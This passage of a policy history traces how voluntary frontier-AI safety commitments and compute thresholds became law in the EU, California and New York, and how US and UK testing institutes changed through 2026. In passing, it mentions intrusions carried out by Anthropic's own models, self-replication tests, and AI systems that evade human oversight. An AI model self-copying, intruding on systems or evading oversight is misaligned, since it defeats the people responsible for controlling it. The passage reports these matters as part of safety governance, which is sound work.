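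*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise the EU threshold to 10²⁶ and review it regularly. That would give the EU the same number as California, New York and South Korea. It would also exempt most of the models in Epoch AI's second group from the automatic presumption, including any as capable as the larger models.

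## Company safety commitments: how promises entered law

Once a compute threshold brings a developer under a law, the developer's main duty is usually to write, publish and follow a frontier safety framework. Anthropic published its framework two years before California made them compulsory. People disagree about whether governments or companies led. Governments may have made companies act by collecting promises in Washington, London and Seoul that legislators later made binding. Or companies may have written the rules, which governments then adopted in a form the industry already accepted. The documents are public and dated, so readers can trace particular ideas, and sometimes phrases, from one to the next.

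### Eight promises at the White House

The promises of July 2023 were broad. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies undertook to:

- have their own staff and outsiders try to make new models misbehave (known as red-teaming)
- share information about risks with governments and each other
- protect the weights of unreleased models
- reward outsiders who report flaws
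- help users recognise AI-generated audio and images
- publish what their models can and can't do
- research risks to society, such as discrimination
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The red-teaming was to cover a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, and its ability to copy itself. But none of the eight promises set out what a company should do if it found one of these abilities.

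The White House called the list of commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies meant their promises to last until regulations covered much the same issues. Paul Scharre also saw the commitments as a first step in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), published three days later. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Adobe, signed in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024.

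### The first framework and METR's part in it

People outside government worked out what a company should do about a bad test result. Paul Christiano and ARC Evals (now METR) were developing "responsible scaling policies". METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defines such a policy as a statement of which capabilities a developer can handle safely with its present safeguards, and when it would be too dangerous to continue.

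METR gave the example of a model that could talk a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. If the developer could not reliably stop users from getting that help, it should not release the model, even to its own staff. If its security was not good enough to prevent theft of the model's weights, it should secure them as well as it could and build no more models with that ability until its security improved. METR hoped this would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry, because the decision to stop would depend on test results.

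Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for labs that handle dangerous germs. It put Anthropic's Claude 2 at level 2. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or succeed half the time on tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if it could not meet the safety requirements for a model's level.

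In the policy, Anthropic wrote that it had designed the commitments in the spirit of the framework from Christiano and ARC Evals, and of "emerging government policy proposals" in Britain, the EU and the United States. It also thanked ARC Evals for substantial advice. The researchers' contribution is much easier to identify in the text than the governments'.

### Britain's request and the Seoul commitments

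That same month Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit. *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies*, a forum post, names seven companies that were asked. Six had replied by 27 October, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, but Inflection had not. The post rated Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies the best, Google DeepMind's much worse and Meta's worse still.

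On the same day, the UK Government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a guide to nine practices. It said that many leading companies had committed to six of them in July. Two more, on monitoring misuse and checking training data, were suggestions for going further. The ninth, listed first, was "responsible capability scaling". Its name and content closely follow METR's idea, in which a company sets risk thresholds in advance, attaches safeguards to each, and prepares to pause if the safeguards are not ready. The idea could easily have reached officials through Christiano, who sat on the advisory board of the British taskforce. Officials also admitted that several companies were already doing this.

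The guide therefore mostly combined American promises with METR's framework, and ministers stressed that it was not government policy. But Donelan's request got competitors to answer the same questions in public. In its reply, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic said it was "heartened" by British support for the idea and wanted every frontier developer to adopt such a policy. A company that has promised to slow down in some circumstances has good reason to want its rivals to promise the same.

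The Seoul commitments of May 2024 combined the same two sets of ideas. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an online collection of AI policy documents, shows that the sixteen companies first reaffirmed all eight White House promises in their original order. The passage on "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights" matches the American text word for word. The rest resembles a responsible scaling policy. Companies would set thresholds for severe risk, explain how they would stay below them, and, "in the extreme", not develop or deploy a model if they could not.

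Several people connected with the earlier policies recognised them in the commitments. In the UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, OpenAI's Anna Makanju compared the commitments to the framework OpenAI had adopted in 2023, and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, welcomed the promise to set "red lines". CSIS thinks the text probably came from several weeks of negotiation with the companies.

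Governments contributed little of the content of company safety policies, but they helped the practice spread. METR's first comparison of these policies, in August 2024, covered three. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) listed twelve, including those of Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. Some of these companies might have written a policy anyway, but the Seoul commitments set a deadline, the Paris summit of February 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute also organised a conference for signatories, according to its *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks*. Ten months after the deadline, however, six of the original sixteen signatories were still missing from METR's list: IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

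### From promises to legal duties

The EU's AI Act gives little detail on how developers should carry out its duties for models with systemic risk. That detail is in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The second draft already included a requirement for companies to adopt a "Safety and Security Framework", and *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) found that it contained the core elements of the company policies. The final version kept this requirement. Signing the code is voluntary, but as Zhang and colleagues explain, signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies have to show this another way.

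In September 2025, California's SB 53 went further by requiring large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. Before the law took effect on 1 January 2026, a company that ignored its own policy in California risked mainly criticism. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, similarly requires developers to describe in detail how they will test for catastrophic risks and which safeguards they will use.

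GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says company frameworks provided a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. This is right about the two American laws and the EU's code of practice, but doubtful for the AI Act itself, because negotiators reached their deal in December 2023, less than three months after Anthropic published the first framework.

Companies also shaped the laws more directly. While the state bills were under debate, Anthropic published a model framework that it recommended to legislators at any level of government. Legislators did not simply copy it, since CSIS found that it lacked the security measures that all the state bills contain. But they repeatedly removed provisions that went beyond what companies were already doing:

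- SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. None of the newer state bills that CSIS compared includes this.
- An early version of the RAISE Act would have barred developers from deploying models that posed too high a risk. Legislators took this out.
- Both SB 53 and the RAISE Act at some point required outside evaluation of models. The final laws only ask developers to disclose whether they used it.

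The companies sometimes lost, as they did over outside evaluation. Illinois approved a bill, SB 315, that makes it compulsory. The EU's code also requires it, unless a model is similar to one already considered safe or the company can't find suitable experts. Yoshua Bengio, one of the code's drafters, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework", while industry complained that the requirement went beyond the Act.

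### One element in four texts

Capability thresholds are central to METR's idea. Unlike compute thresholds, they depend on what a model can do. METR presents several versions side by side, and together with the Seoul text they show what changed on the way into law.

| Text | How it describes a threshold | Who decides where it lies | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, as of May 2025 | A model could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" obtain and use weapons of mass destruction | Anthropic | Anthropic must apply stronger safeguards |
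| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable" | The company, with input from trusted actors such as its home government | The company follows a process it set in advance, and in the extreme does not develop or deploy the model |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Risk tiers that are "measurable" and based on capabilities, including at least one the model has not reached | The company | The company estimates when its models might pass the highest tier |
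| SB 53, 2025 | The developer assesses "whether a frontier model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk" | The company | The company applies the safeguards its own framework describes |

Anthropic's policy is the most specific of the four. It describes who might misuse the model and for what, so an outsider could at least argue about whether a model had crossed the threshold. The Seoul text had to suit sixteen companies and gives only a general standard. SB 53 is binding but even more general, because it requires developers to explain their approach to thresholds without setting any.

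In all four cases the company sets the threshold. At Seoul, 27 countries agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. These would have let governments decide what was too dangerous, but neither the EU's code nor SB 53 contains any.

### Where the policies and laws agree

METR checked the twelve company policies for nine elements.

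| Element | Policies that include it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 12 |
| Oversight of whether the company follows its policy | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| When and how often to test | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing that brings out a model's full abilities | 7 |

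Every company promised safeguards and oversight, but a third of them did not say when they would stop developing a model. The policies also differ more than these counts show. On biological weapons, for example, OpenAI's threshold depends on how much more a model helps novices than the tools available in 2021 did, while Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI. The same model could cross one company's threshold but not the other's. Cohere and Nvidia focus less on catastrophes than the other companies do. METR, which had helped to invent the idea of such policies, recorded whether each element was present but did not assess its quality.

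CSIS compared nine texts: six American state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's code, the Seoul commitments and Anthropic's proposal to legislators. All nine include provisions for developers to adopt and publish a safety framework and to assess and reduce risks. Most also include whistleblower protections, although the Seoul commitments and the final RAISE Act do not.

The American bills and the EU's code differ mainly in which risks they cover. All the American bills cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control, and most add loss of control. The EU's code also covers risks to society, such as large-scale manipulation. SB 53 and the RAISE Act use the term "catastrophic" only for very large harms, with cutoffs of 50 deaths and $1 billion in damage, whereas a single death can be a serious incident in the EU. SB 53 normally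 gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to life, while the EU's deadlines range from 2 to 15 days depending on the harm.

CSIS calls the shared measures the minimum everyone could agree on. It also suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", because New York and Massachusetts quickly moved their own bills towards it once California had settled on disclosure. The documents largely support CSIS's view that the frameworks evolved together. Researchers and Anthropic supplied the central idea, governments got more companies to adopt it, and legislators made it binding. The companies had the most influence at this last stage, over what the laws left out.

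### Whether companies kept their promises

A law based on company practice is worth more if companies do what they say. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the sixteen companies that had signed the 2023 commitments kept them. They broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats, and looked for answers in material the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each company on every question. They agreed about 76% of the time and settled the rest with their co-authors.

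The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where eleven got zero and none got full marks. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure is possible, because there were three questions on the subject and the five companies that scored anything could have earned at most two points each, or ten of the 48 available (about 21%).

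These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may be less than what they did. Only one of the eight promises was about publishing information, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures private. Some scores are also too high. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated content, partly because those that made no images or audio automatically got full marks. The study also cannot show that the promises changed anything, since Forum members may already have had these practices.

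Later assessments of the Seoul commitments are not much more encouraging. CSIS cites a tracker that gave Anthropic a B– and other leading developers a C or worse. It also cites a rating by SaferAI, a non-profit, in which the best company scored 34% for the maturity of its risk management. Both sets of scores depend heavily on the graders' views of good practice.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

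Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate safeguards were in place. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

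METR had anticipated this problem in 2023, when it suggested that a policy could let a company continue if its competitors' models posed unacceptable risks and it had tried everything else, including campaigning for regulation. The company would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic instead removed the promise. Keeping it with METR's exception would have left it as the default and made breaking it embarrassing.

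In its place, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has recommendations for the whole industry, regular risk reports with some outside review, and a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of goals. One goal was to build an internal system that could find ways around the safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as outsiders who are offered rewards for finding them. Anthropic met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The work is useful and outsiders can check the date, but a goal like this does not commit the company to stop if it falls short.

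Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that after the change many people who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word, and that some now considered all such promises worthless. Anthropic's later conduct suggests that calling them worthless goes too far. In April 2026 it limited its Mythos model to vetted organisations because the model was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. In November it delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to improve protections against unauthorised hacking. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the delay could be extended in January. By then Anthropic's own policy no longer promised a pause, and no law required one. As CSIS says of Mythos, another company might have decided differently.

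The revision also exposed a weakness in laws that rely on company frameworks. SB 53 had been in force for less than eight weeks when Anthropic dropped its promise. The law requires developers to follow their frameworks but not to include a promise to stop, so it could not preserve the commitment. The Seoul text also did little to preserve it, because it allows companies to change their approach if they publicly explain why, which Anthropic did.

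### Whether promises are a good trial for laws

Supporters of voluntary commitments can reply that these were never meant to be the final rules. METR called them a "testbed" for regulation. Companies could try tests and safeguards quickly, outsiders could criticise the results, and governments could then write better laws and hire people with practical experience. METR also said the commitments would not be enough by themselves.

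Some evidence suggests that companies' voluntary commitments influenced later rules. Pistillo describes researchers' complaints that the early company thresholds were too vague for outsiders to verify, and the EU's code later required risk tiers to be measurable. In California, SB 1047 failed in 2024, before most companies had published a framework, and SB 53 passed a year later. SB 53 was also much weaker, so the frameworks don't fully explain why it passed. But it is harder for a company to call a duty unworkable when it says it already performs that duty.

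As a trial, though, the process had serious flaws. The White House created no way to check whether companies kept their promises, and Wang and colleagues published their scores two years later. California and New York then passed their laws without good evidence that the frameworks reduced risk. Legislators dropped shutdown requirements and compulsory outside evaluation because of opposition, not because tests had shown that they failed.

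The one clear finding from the voluntary period is that a company under competitive pressure may not keep a promise to pause. That finding came too late to shape SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The obvious remedy is a duty that also binds competitors, which the federal law Amodei proposed in November 2026 would create.

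## What survived the policy changes of 2025 and 2026

Rishi Sunak lost office in July 2024 and Joe Biden left the White House in January 2025, so both of the governments that announced safety institutes at Bletchley were out of office within fifteen months of the summit. People disagree about whether the institutes, and the policies other governments had borrowed, depended on those two leaders. If they did, the next governments would probably have let them lapse, but most of the work would probably have continued if companies, security officials or legislators had come to want it for their own reasons.

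The UK and the United States both removed the word "safety" from their AI institutes' names in 2025, and the United States renamed its institute again in 2026. Changes in staff, money and testing are a better guide to what survived than the names are.

### The reversals of 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Developers no longer had to tell the federal government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and a rule the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 to make those reports routine never took effect. The US AI Safety Institute survived because it was part of NIST and didn't depend on the order alone. Its testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic stayed in place.

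Three weeks later, the United States and Britain refused to sign the main statement of the Paris AI Action Summit, which about sixty countries, including China, supported. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not cover national security enough. The statement was not binding, so refusing to sign it took no money or staff from either country's institute. But the American institute had already lost standing. It had no part in the summit, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025).

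Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute later that week. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said its work would not change, but he set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office and said the institute would not focus on freedom of speech. After the change, there was less room for research like the 2023 demonstration of class bias in a model. The institute's main work, testing frontier models, continued. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), put its technical staff at over a hundred in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*.

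In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Raimondo's successor, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reports that CAISI would pay more attention to the commercial potential of AI while still evaluating safety and vulnerabilities. A source told Axios that an early draft of the announcement gave it largely the same responsibilities as before. Over the following year CAISI published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and asked for comments on how to deploy AI agents securely.

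The center's duties did change. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, it now concentrates on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and assesses the AI systems of America's adversaries. It is also supposed to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, though Raimondo had founded the institute partly to build common methods with them.

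In December 2025 Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and telling agencies to look for federal money they could withhold from states with laws the administration considered onerous. The order made state laws riskier to pass and defend, but it could not repeal them or remove any company's duties under them. The two states with the most important frontier rules went ahead. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order, and California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January. Overriding the state laws would require Congress, and in June 2026 Ryan Baasch, a White House economic adviser, was still working for a federal law to do so, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

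### The American institute loses its independence

CAISI's testing seemed to be going well in the spring of 2026. In May it announced agreements to conduct assessments both before and after release, which Axios described as a sharp change for an administration that had put speed first. But CAISI's leadership was unstable. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, was reportedly forced out as director after four days, and Chris Fall replaced him.

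The more serious changes began in June, when officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the administration carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The pause may not have applied to everything, since NIST's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out a week after that report. By November, however, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, described a "tiny" division with no permanent leader that had stopped publishing its research.

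White House officials had meanwhile taken over much of the center's management. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that in about April Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help run the center. In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) found in November that staff had also been reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence.

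The center also got its third name in this period, for unrelated reasons. On 29 September Trump ordered the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* explains, and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The order behind this harmless change was public, whereas the public learned of the senior staff's move from unnamed officials.

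### The order of June 2026

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, less than two weeks after backing away from an almost identical draft. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that David Sacks had dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". The draft would have let developers give the government access to a model for up to 90 days, and the final version reduced that limit to 30 days.

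*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a classified way of measuring how good a model is at hacking and related tasks, and a voluntary framework for companies that build "covered frontier models". The director of the NSA would use the classified measure to decide which models fall into that category.

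Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order links early access to the security of critical infrastructure, and elsewhere names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples. Early access is apparently meant to let defenders use a powerful model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers can get a similar one.

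The 30 days are therefore counted back from the release to trusted partners, not from the public release. Because 30 days is the maximum, a company could offer a week and still comply with the order.

People disagreed about whether the review was really voluntary. Lennett quotes Senator Bernie Sanders saying that the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans", while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called its voluntarism a fiction. There was soon some evidence for Thierer's view. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its new Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The ban included foreigners working in the United States, even at Anthropic, so the company switched the models off for everyone (Fortune, 2026). Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the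 Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

The government had not published that directive either, so Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* had to rely on Anthropic's description of it. A company deciding whether to volunteer a model for review in July would have known that, if it declined, the government might order it to withdraw the model and not publish the order.

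### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August. Officials went through it with companies at the White House three days later, and Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that those present agreed to the arrangement. The White House said it had no plans to publish the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that it was still unpublished on 10 September. The administration later declined to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act. The two sides had reached an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

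Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). Axios' sources said the framework covers only closed models (those kept on the developer's own servers) that have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either term. During the review, the developer limits its own employees' access to the model, stores it in a high-security environment and keeps detailed logs of who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which makes sense because a test of an early version can miss abilities that later training adds.

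Leaving out open models is harder to defend on security grounds. Anyone can download an open model and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall it, so a review could prevent harm only if it came before release. The best argument for the exclusion is that many open models come from China, where developers would have no reason to volunteer for review, so a review would mainly have burdened their American competitors.

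There is also a case for some secrecy, because publishing exact tests of hacking ability could help developers train models to do well on them or show attackers what the government can't detect. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified. But the framework itself is not classified. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to withhold the framework "baffling" and said the country could not regulate such important technology with secret, voluntary rules.

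The arrangement has other weaknesses. The NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research centres as assessors, since they have secure facilities and don't take money from developers. It also recommends that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. CISA, another agency in charge, had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute.

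### A revival or a response to new models

The 2026 order might look like a late return to Biden's policy, but the two differ in almost every detail.

| | Order of October 2023 | Order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for mainly biological data | Models that the NSA judges to have advanced cyber capabilities |
| Threshold | Published | Classified |
| What developers do | Report training plans, security measures and test results | Give the government access to the model, if they choose |
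| Legal force | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Role of NIST | Develops standards and guidance on testing | One of several bodies consulted |

Biden's order required companies to provide information about their models and tests. Trump's later order is weaker because companies can ignore it, but it goes further by requesting the models themselves. That request resembles what the British and American institutes had been doing by agreement since 2024, and Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework was expected to mirror evaluations already under way.

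New capabilities explain the timing better. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) traces the abandoned May draft partly to Mythos, which Anthropic had restricted in April. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector, and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles took his concerns seriously. Sacks had left his White House post earlier in the year. The order's contents fit this account, since it deals with hacking and leaves out biological weapons and loss of control, which Biden's officials and the Bletchley signatories had both considered.

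Most of the year's best-known security incidents became public after the order, so they can't have prompted it. The Hugging Face intrusion came in July, and Anthropic then confirmed three similar intrusions by its own models. These incidents may have influenced the framework, which officials were still writing, or strengthened support for it.

The administration therefore had a new reason to test models, but used an existing method. Recent US efforts had left it a testing unit, company agreements and two years of practice. Without them, the NSA could probably still have tested Mythos, but it would have had to negotiate access from scratch.

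### Britain keeps testing but passes no law

Britain offers a cleaner test of whether an institute can survive its founder's departure from office, because no new prime minister was hostile to it. Labour kept Sunak's institute and at first planned to strengthen it. In November 2024 Kyle said he would legislate within a year to make the companies' testing promises binding and give the institute more independence from ministers, but no such bill appeared. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed it partly to align with the Trump administration, which suggests that the change of president set British policy back more than the change of prime minister did.

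The government has since abolished the technology department that housed the institute. The reorganisation gave AI a higher position in government, at least formally. Narayan, the AI minister, attends cabinet, and his October speech appeared under the names of the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The institute kept its name and its testing role, but Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as facing a difficult balance between keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese developments and answering louder calls for regulation.

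On 12 October 2026 ministers announced several measures, set out in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The government would expand two pilots in which frontier models had helped find and fix more than a thousand possible weaknesses in its systems. Officials would also prepare for a serious incident involving AI agents, which could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for, and look at how organisations might report near misses. The institute was already testing the newest models, after work with their developers and the US government.

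The nearest thing to a new law was a promise to "explore" changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, including protection against AI systems that evade human oversight. Ministers said the changes would protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities, and that they would work out the details with the operators who would have to carry them out. That suggests the duties would fall more on the organisations that AI might harm than on the companies that train it. Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told developers not to release a system whose risks they could not control, though he had no power to stop them from doing so.

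On 18 November a House of Commons committee went further, calling for a separate regulator in its report *Guardrails for Growth*. There is a good argument for separating testing from regulation, since companies may share less with testers who can also fine them. But a new regulator would lack the institute's expertise at first and would have to rely on its findings. By convention the government has two months to reply, so ministers could still reject the proposal.

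### The Paris Declaration

In September 2026 Finland and Norway led a call for control of frontier AI models. Neither country has its own seat in the international network of institutes, so the demand no longer came only from the governments that had started the policy. On 9 November nine governments and nine companies signed a longer text in Paris, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs published. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The United States and China did not sign, but three large American developers, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, did.

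The Declaration is unusually open about its sources, crediting the G7's Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments, a G7 meeting on AI at Evian, a United Nations Security Council meeting of 23 September and a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Its signatories wanted to base a common evaluation framework on existing ones, and they gave the institutes' network a role in making results comparable between countries. Government testing and company promises, two parts of the policy that began in 2023, are therefore easy to recognise in the text, which acknowledges where the promises came from but doesn't mention training computation.

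Some of the commitments went beyond earlier agreements. Signatories agreed to publish their evaluation findings in a standard format, except for sensitive ones. The American center had by then stopped publishing. Developers promised mechanisms to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. SB 1047 would have required something similar, but this is weak evidence of borrowing, because anyone worried about losing control of a machine is likely to think of an off switch.

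The Declaration also shows how much support had shifted since Seoul. Google, Meta and xAI had signed the 2024 commitments but did not sign in Paris. Only four of the ten members of the institutes' network took part as governments. Britain had rejected the 2025 Paris statement for neglecting security, but it accepted the Declaration, which directly addresses cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control.

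### The American talks with China

The United States dealt with China separately. Axios reported that it announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents after a summit in September 2026. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account emphasised keeping AI under human control.

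These talks drew more on Biden's diplomacy than on his domestic policy. American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2026 Bessent described a broader understanding, that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. China's insistence on human control also came partly from its own 2021 norms. An incident channel could be useful without shared tests or thresholds, as long as each side believes the other's warnings.

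### Which ideas lasted best

Judged by what happened after their sponsors left office, government testing lasted best, company safety frameworks came second and compute thresholds third.

| Idea | US federal government | Britain | Elsewhere by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing | Continued, with more companies but less openness and more White House control | Continued under two later prime ministers | Endorsed in the Paris Declaration |
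| Company safety frameworks | New voluntary accord in September 2026, no federal law | No law | Required in California and New York, and part of the EU's code |
| Compute thresholds | Revoked in January 2025 and left out of the 2026 order | Never adopted | Written into rules in the EU, California, New York and South Korea |

The ranking depends on what counts as survival. The American institute did worse than its testing, because it lost its independence while other agencies took up the work. Frameworks spread steadily, but the practice can outlast an important commitment, as it did when Anthropic removed its promise to pause. Counting only binding laws would put thresholds near the top and government testing near the bottom.

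Legal form explains some of what lasted, but not the overall ranking. A president can revoke an executive order in a day but can't repeal a statute. The compute threshold in Biden's order disappeared with the order, while the one in the EU's AI Act stayed in force. For the same reason, Trump's December 2025 order left SB 53 and the RAISE Act standing. But government testing carried on in both Washington and London, even though it had the weakest legal basis of the three in each.

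Domestic support explains the ranking better. Companies had agreed to testing and had little reason to end it, and Bessent wanted to know what Mythos could do. Testing also had support in the Senate. In *CAISI Letter*, Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, asked the White House to let the center keep working and, as far as possible, publishing. He praised it for exposing security flaws in DeepSeek's models, a reason for testing unrelated to Biden's. The compute threshold had no comparable supporters in the federal government, and Google and later Sacks opposed it. When Trump revoked the order in January 2025, few if any models had passed 10²⁶ operations, so hardly anyone lost anything they were using.

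One weakness of this explanation is that supporters of a policy are easy to find once it has survived. Budd's letter is useful partly because it dates from June 2026, before the outcome was clear. The letter had limited success, since testing continued but the center had stopped publishing by November. American support for learning what the models could do was evidently strong, and much stronger than support for telling the public.

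Foreign adoption did little to protect policies in Washington. The EU's threshold was already law when Trump revoked the American one, and ten jurisdictions had institutes or similar bodies when Lutnick renamed the US institute. At most, the other institutes gave the administration a reason to keep a body that could represent American interests among them. Foreign pressure held back policy in Britain, where ministers reportedly delayed their testing law to avoid a disagreement with Trump. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations survived outside Washington. The three other jurisdictions that chose it all did so after the federal government had dropped it.

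## Whether sharing a policy design makes it more robust

A policy is robust if it keeps working when governments, technology or industry cooperation change. Foreign adoption did little to protect AI policies in Washington, but it kept some of them going elsewhere, which is one reason to think shared designs last better. The counterargument is that governments with the same design also share its mistakes. A second government running the same tests can continue them if the first loses interest, but it won't make up for flaws in the tests themselves.

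### What governments gain

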